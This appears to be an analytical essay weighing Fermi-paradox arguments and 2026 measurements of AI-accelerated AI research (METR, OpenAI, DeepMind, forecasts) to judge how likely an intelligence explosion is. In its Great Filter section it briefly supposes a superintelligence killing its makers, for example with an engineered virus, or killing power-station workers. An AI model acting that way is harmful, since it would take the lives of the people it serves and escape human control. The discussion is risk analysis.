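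The result largely follows from these games' assumptions that contact has no value and an attack has no downside for the attacker. Naudé acknowledges that an attack might reveal the attacker's position to someone stronger. He also makes the opposite argument, that competition for limited resources would drive an alien superintelligence to colonise the galaxy before its rivals do. Hanson similarly asks why probes that travel to other stars to destroy life would not settle there too.

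The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations which leave major decisions to AI would become too rational to expand for prestige or romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) replies that they would still have good reasons to send backups of their knowledge to other stars. In his formula, the backups are worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would otherwise end the civilisation, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the backups.

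A civilisation with automated industry in space could easily supply the energy to launch an interstellar probe. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. Ivliev expects a mature machine civilisation to send small probes that spend most of their time switched off, and infrared surveys of galaxies would miss these.

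Ivliev thinks that old, stable civilisations able to send probes probably never arose within reach of the Solar System, because it is implausible that all of them would decline and we have found no clear artefacts. But the lack of artefacts is weak evidence, since he himself calls the search for them underdeveloped and expects any in the Solar System to be small and inactive. He prefers the view that no one came because that view doesn't require many civilisations to coordinate, though the same is true of the view that probes are here and too small for us to notice.

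We might already be seeing other civilisations without recognising them. Centauri Dreams' *New Uses for the Eschaton* (2025) cites the novelist Karl Schroeder's suggestion that a sufficiently advanced civilisation would be indistinguishable from nature, and speculates that the first one we detect may be dying. Nothing we see rules out hidden civilisations, but astronomers already explain stars and galaxies well without them. The main reason to believe in them is a prior belief that civilisations are common.

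### AI that destroys its makers

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is the Great Filter. He expects AI to advance much faster than space travel, so civilisations face its dangers while still living on one planet. Rival groups might use AI in weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus. On this view, a civilisation that communicates by radio lasts only 100 to 200 years.

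Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the other factors, the number of such civilisations in the Milky Way at any time is N = 0.01 × L, where L is their average lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, few enough to explain why radio searches have found none.

A few long-lived civilisations can greatly raise the average lifetime, L. If 999 civilisations in 1,000 last 150 years and the other lasts ten million, L is about 10,150 years and N is about 100. Nearly all the civilisations alive at any time would then be long-lived. Sandberg and his colleagues argue more generally that a filter which destroyed only 99% of civilisations would do little to explain the silence. Bostrom, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the Great Filter, dismisses asteroids and supervolcanoes as candidates because some civilisations would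 be lucky enough to escape them. He considers dangerous technologies more plausible, since every civilisation might discover the same ones.

Another problem with attributing the silent sky to superintelligences that kill their makers is that the machines would still be there. Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. Centauri Dreams points out that searches should then detect its activities, and the EA Forum's entry concludes that an intelligence explosion is probably not the Great Filter. A note to that entry says the researcher Katja Grace seems to have been the first to notice the problem, in 2010.

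Garrett's proposal explains the silence better if the machines do not survive either. An AI-driven nuclear war could destroy both sides' computers, and an AI might kill the people who run its power stations before it can replace them. But such a war could happen before any machine reached superintelligence. If that is how most civilisations end, the sky is silent because intelligence explosions rarely happen. If superintelligences do arise but usually destroy themselves, intelligence explosions could be common, but nearly all superintelligences would have to fail before they spread.

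### Explosions that are rarer or weaker than supposed

Perhaps self-improvement usually stalls. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* proposes that the sky is silent either because humanity is unique or because the growth trends fade before they produce anything astronomers could see. The second explanation would be good evidence against unlimited growth but much weaker evidence against superintelligence, because a machine can be superintelligent by Chalmers's definition without rebuilding a galaxy.

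Travel between stars may also be harder than it looks. Ivliev describes a proposal by Geoffrey Landis in which each civilisation can travel only a limited distance and some colonies never send out others. Settlement then spreads in patches and leaves large regions empty, possibly including ours. But a superintelligence would have millions of years to extend its range, and 10-kilogram probes do not seem to require godlike technology.

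An empty sky can also lower the estimated chance of an explosion on Earth. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that technological species are common and, independently, a 50% chance that such species usually cause an explosion that others can see. Silence is surprising only if both are true. With the same 5% chance of missing a visible explosion, the probability that species usually cause one falls from 50% to 34%. For someone who was 90% sure that technological species are rare, it falls only to 48%.

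*SIA says AI is no big threat* reaches a stronger conclusion using the self-indication assumption, which favours universes with many observers like us, and so favours one where many species reach our stage and then almost all fail. If the assumption makes common technological species 1,000 times as likely in the example above, the probability that they usually cause a visible explosion falls to about 5%. A believer who uses this assumption to argue that the universe is crowded must also accept that it makes a visible explosion on Earth much less likely.

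The argument applies only to intelligence explosions that would transform a large part of the universe. It gives no reason to doubt that machines could far surpass us and stay on Earth.

### Civilisations that arrive soon after their light

The sky may look empty because anyone who could see an expanding civilisation would soon be inside it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by Hanson and three co-authors, models "loud" civilisations that spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations like ours from appearing there.

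If such a civilisation starts a billion light years away, its first light takes a billion years to reach us. At 90% of the speed of light, its frontier arrives only about 111 million years later. A slower frontier would leave us much more time to notice it. The table ignores the expansion of the universe. Its last column gives the share of all the places and times from which a new civilisation's light could have reached us by now where its frontier would have reached us too. This share is the cube of the frontier's speed, expressed as a fraction of the speed of light.

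| Speed of expansion, as a share of the speed of light | Warning time from a billion light years away | Share from which the frontier would already be here |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 billion years | 4% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 13% |
| 75% | 333 million years | 42% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 73% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 97% |

If loud civilisations expanded at 33% of the speed of light, most of those whose light has reached us would still be on their way, so we should expect to see them if they are common. At 99%, nearly all of them would already be here, and we would not exist to look for them. This is an observation selection effect, because only people whom these civilisations have not reached can see an empty sky. Hanson and his co-authors conclude that loud civilisations, if they exist, probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

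This makes the earlier update much smaller. If 70% of observers like us in a universe where explosions are common would see an empty sky, our belief that they are common falls only from 50% to 41%, not to 5%. Explosions would only have to spread very fast for this to happen, and would not have to be quiet.

The model could also explain why humans appeared so early. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, and if intelligence requires several hard steps, most of it should appear around those stars, long after today. But loud civilisations would fill the universe first, so any new intelligent life would have to appear before then. Hanson and his colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

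The model behind those estimates works out how often loud civilisations appear by assuming that humanity might soon become one and that our date is typical of when they start, so it can't show that any exist. Our early arrival is also much less puzzling if most planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. Aaronson notes that Hanson takes our position outside any expanding civilisation as given, even though that position is strange if such civilisations will eventually contain trillions of times more experiences than the worlds outside them.

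The model implies that Earth is unlikely to have many neighbours and also produce a great expansion. If our galaxy has contained even one other quiet civilisation, on average, then fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become loud. If one is active there now, then fewer than one in ten million can, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. If humanity is typical, its chance of becoming loud would be just as small.

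### If the explosion happened outside our universe

In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, Jesse Prinz gave another version of the claim that a singularity has already happened. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument. Futurism's *Matrix Math* summarises it as the idea that advanced civilisations will build detailed simulations of their ancestors, and that the simulated people may then build simulations of their own. If each original civilisation ran 999 simulated ones of the same size, only one person in 1,000 would live in an original.

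Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have probably created us in a simulation. We could then learn nothing about them from the silence of the sky, because they could have simulated any sky they chose. He added that they would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them. On this view, our chance of having our own singularity falls as the general likelihood of singularities rises.

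Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but doubts the last step. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once and collect statistics at the end, much as scientists leave programs running overnight. Nobody would watch most of them. The simulations the creators do observe are the most dangerous to them, since a clever inhabitant might influence an observer. The creators may be able to stop unobserved simulations from leaking. If so, they would have little reason to destroy us.

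Destruction by our creators would count as one of Chalmers's defeaters, but the possibility matters to anyone who calls an intelligence explosion on Earth near-certain. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that we are simulated, and a 20% chance that our creators would stop us in time if we are, they can't put the probability of an explosion here above 90%.

Prinz's argument also weakens its own premise that a singularity is likely. The evidence for that premise comes from computers, brains and AI research in our world. If our world is a simulation, its creators may have given it different physics from their own, so what we learn here about building intelligent machines may not apply to them. Bostrom concluded more cautiously that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none that can run them choose to, or we are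 almost certainly living in one.

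## What direct evidence says about feasibility and timing

The forecast for Earth depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, which we can't infer from the number of planets or the record of past technologies. In 2026, evaluators and AI companies published several measurements of this speedup. The data come from a few companies and cover little more than a year of faster progress, but unlike the statistical arguments, they concern the self-improvement loop itself.

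### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

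The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

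Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR also reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

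Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for this debate and one of the hardest to verify. METR's judgement deserves weight because it took no payment from Anthropic and its staff saw the evidence, but the public has to treat that judgement as expert testimony.

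Anthropic had been more cautious about its own pace in its public August risk report, which said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter for a forecast, but readers of the public report could easily have imagined a much smaller speed-up.

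### How much faster researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She reasons that AI capability grows through both computing power and better software, so if computing power is growing no faster than before, software has to account for the whole speedup.

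Suppose software used to supply half of the progress. For the total to go from 1 to 2, software's contribution has to go from 0.5 to 1.5, so software must improve three times as fast. If software supplied two-thirds of the progress, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone makes software progress only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

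The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. Cotra says her figure could be substantially higher or lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Data from METR (2026) suggest that more recent models do speed developers up, but the trials have become less reliable, partly because many developers are reluctant to work without AI.

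Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace, because ideas get harder to find. A company could therefore report every year that AI does a larger share of its research, while its models improve no faster than the year before.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a different kind of measurement from OpenAI, pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining but before any further training. The test text came from OpenAI's own code. Loss is given as log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower scores are better. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to 47%.

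overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He thinks pretraining research could conceivably see an avalanche of fundamental advances like the one in mathematics "as soon as 2027".

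Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

The ratio is so high partly because the old rate was so low. The 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of decline at 0.022 a year. After GPT-4, loss hardly changed for a long time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though they came out almost three years apart.

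OpenAI's models improved greatly in those three years, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Because pretraining loss missed most of the progress before 2026, it can't be used to measure how much overall progress has sped up since. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve, published in response to OpenAI's, and stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

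Broader measures have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices, including ECI, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss fell sharply. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in pretraining.

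AI may not have caused the fall in loss either. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The data are also somewhat uncertain, because the test set is small and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but much weaker evidence of self-improvement.

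### Google DeepMind and the choice of experiments

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

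This shows that AI can write most of a laboratory's code without making the laboratory's models improve noticeably faster. If writing code took up 20% of research time and AI reduced that to zero, research would be only 1.25 times as fast.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. His remark and the October report could both be true, despite the apparent reversal. AI's contribution may have grown during the autumn, or it may have been large all along but only made up for ideas getting harder to find. The October report is better evidence because it rests on an index, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure.

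*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments, which is a different part of research from writing code. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them, so a model couldn't score well just by being a better programmer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the standard, which was the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

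The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it grows eightfold in nine months, so the best model nine months earlier would have been about 29% as efficient as the experts' best attempts. This bears on the objection that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory that chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently can learn as much as if it had 2.3 times the computing power. But eight tasks are a small sample, and good judgement on them may not carry over to the largest training runs, where mistakes are most expensive.

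### A single speed-up or a rising pace

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, this does not show that the pace will keep rising. The table shows three ways the pace could double in the second year, with each year's progress measured against a normal year before the speed-up.

| What happens | Progress in years 1 to 4 | Total after 4 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
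| One good year | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 11 |
| A lasting doubling | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 7 | 19 |
| A pace that doubles every year | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15 | 1,023 |

All three are identical for the first two years. By the tenth year, the last has produced as much progress as the old pace would in more than a thousand years, compared with 19 years for a lasting doubling.

Strong evidence that the pace has doubled doesn't show whether it doubled once or is doubling every year. Suppose someone starts with a 40% belief that the pace has not changed, 30% that it has doubled once, and 30% that it is doubling every year. A measurement ten times as likely under either kind of speed-up as under no change raises each of the last two beliefs to 47% and lowers the first to 6%. This person is right to believe more strongly in yearly doubling, but the two kinds of speed-up remain equally likely, and no further evidence about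 the second year could raise the belief in yearly doubling above 50%.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a good case for a one-time speed-up in AI progress. The ECI scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when it also became about twice as fast, and it looks roughly linear before and after that change. AI assistance might explain Anthropic's speed-up, but it can't also explain OpenAI's, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough. A simpler explanation may be that both companies got a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later.

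Epoch AI also found that AI capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived. One of its four measures, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with these limits, which fits the idea that this training drove the gains on the other measures.

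METR's staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not see, and they reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. They accept that other factors were at work in late 2025 but attribute most of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone who looks only at public models could believe that progress jumped suddenly and then continued at the same pace as before, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those models do count against the first row of the table, but they don't distinguish the second row from the third.

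Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. He thinks it strongly supports an earlier date for full automation of AI research, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. It supports an intelligence explosion only moderately, since that depends on whether progress would keep accelerating after automation even with a fixed amount of computing power. He divides the loop into three links:

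- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before.
- More labour increases the total research effort. The doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but experiments could still hold research back later.
- More effort produces more capable AI. Part of the recent progress came from research having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so this link may also be stronger than he thought.

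On the second link, he also worries that some discoveries may require ever larger training runs. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", although his research with Daniel Eth provides some of the main support for the idea.

Cotra takes the possibility of a rising pace very seriously, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The next measurements have to test whether it does compound. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic should still be moving at about twice its old pace in late 2027, but if the pace doubles every year, it should be moving at about four times the old pace by then.

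A smaller rise would be much harder to detect. If the measured speed-up went from 1.9 to 2.5 next year, it would still be within METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is also getting harder. When the best models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, the next model can't score much higher, however much better it is, so a real acceleration might look like a slowdown.

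### The Cambridge paper

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. The paper came from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports its main figures, which come from Anthropic:

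| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of research and development done by AI with only light supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The second row is more informative, because DeepMind's experience shows that a high share of code can mean little. But the rise from 1% to 26% is consistent with very different futures. If the share keeps growing by five percentage points a month, it will reach 90% around September 2027. If it follows an S-curve through the same two points, it will reach 90% around January 2027. It could also level off at 40% if the remaining work is much harder. The tasks that AI has taken over may not be the ones that determine the pace of research. Even if 26% of the work took no time, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

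Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They add that a leading developer with expert-level AI could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. That would remove the shortage of labour, but not necessarily the shortage of computing power for experiments.

According to the paper, an intelligence explosion "could" compress years of progress into months or less, and once one begins, "the window for action may close". The paper doesn't claim that an explosion is inevitable, and it would make little sense if it did, because it calls for governments to prepare while there is still time. Someone who thinks an explosion has only a 20% chance of happening could sign the same warning.

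### Forecasts and their record

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These figures are very high for something so close, but well below 95%.

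Their main evidence is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. Cotra, Davidson and Mowshowitz also base much of their reasoning on Anthropic, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If METR's estimate were much too high, all of these forecasts would need to be moved later.

Surveys cover a wider range of opinion but go out of date quickly. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about an argument like Good's, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of respondents gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, and only about one in ten put the chance above 80%. Grace's team had found much the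 same in 2016. The results are a useful baseline but predate reasoning models and all measurements made in 2026.

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and checked its short-term predictions in 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

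Expectations about research automation have moved in the same direction. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. Thirteen months later, the Cambridge paper's extrapolation pointed to mid-2028. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress this year only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

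These misses are a good reason to expect AI to pass the next benchmark, and perhaps to automate research, sooner than cautious forecasters think. They are weaker evidence about what happens after automation. The Olympiad question was about a well-defined task whose answers people can check. Forecasters could underestimate AI on many such tasks and still be right about whether progress will keep accelerating once machines do all the research, or even be too optimistic about it.
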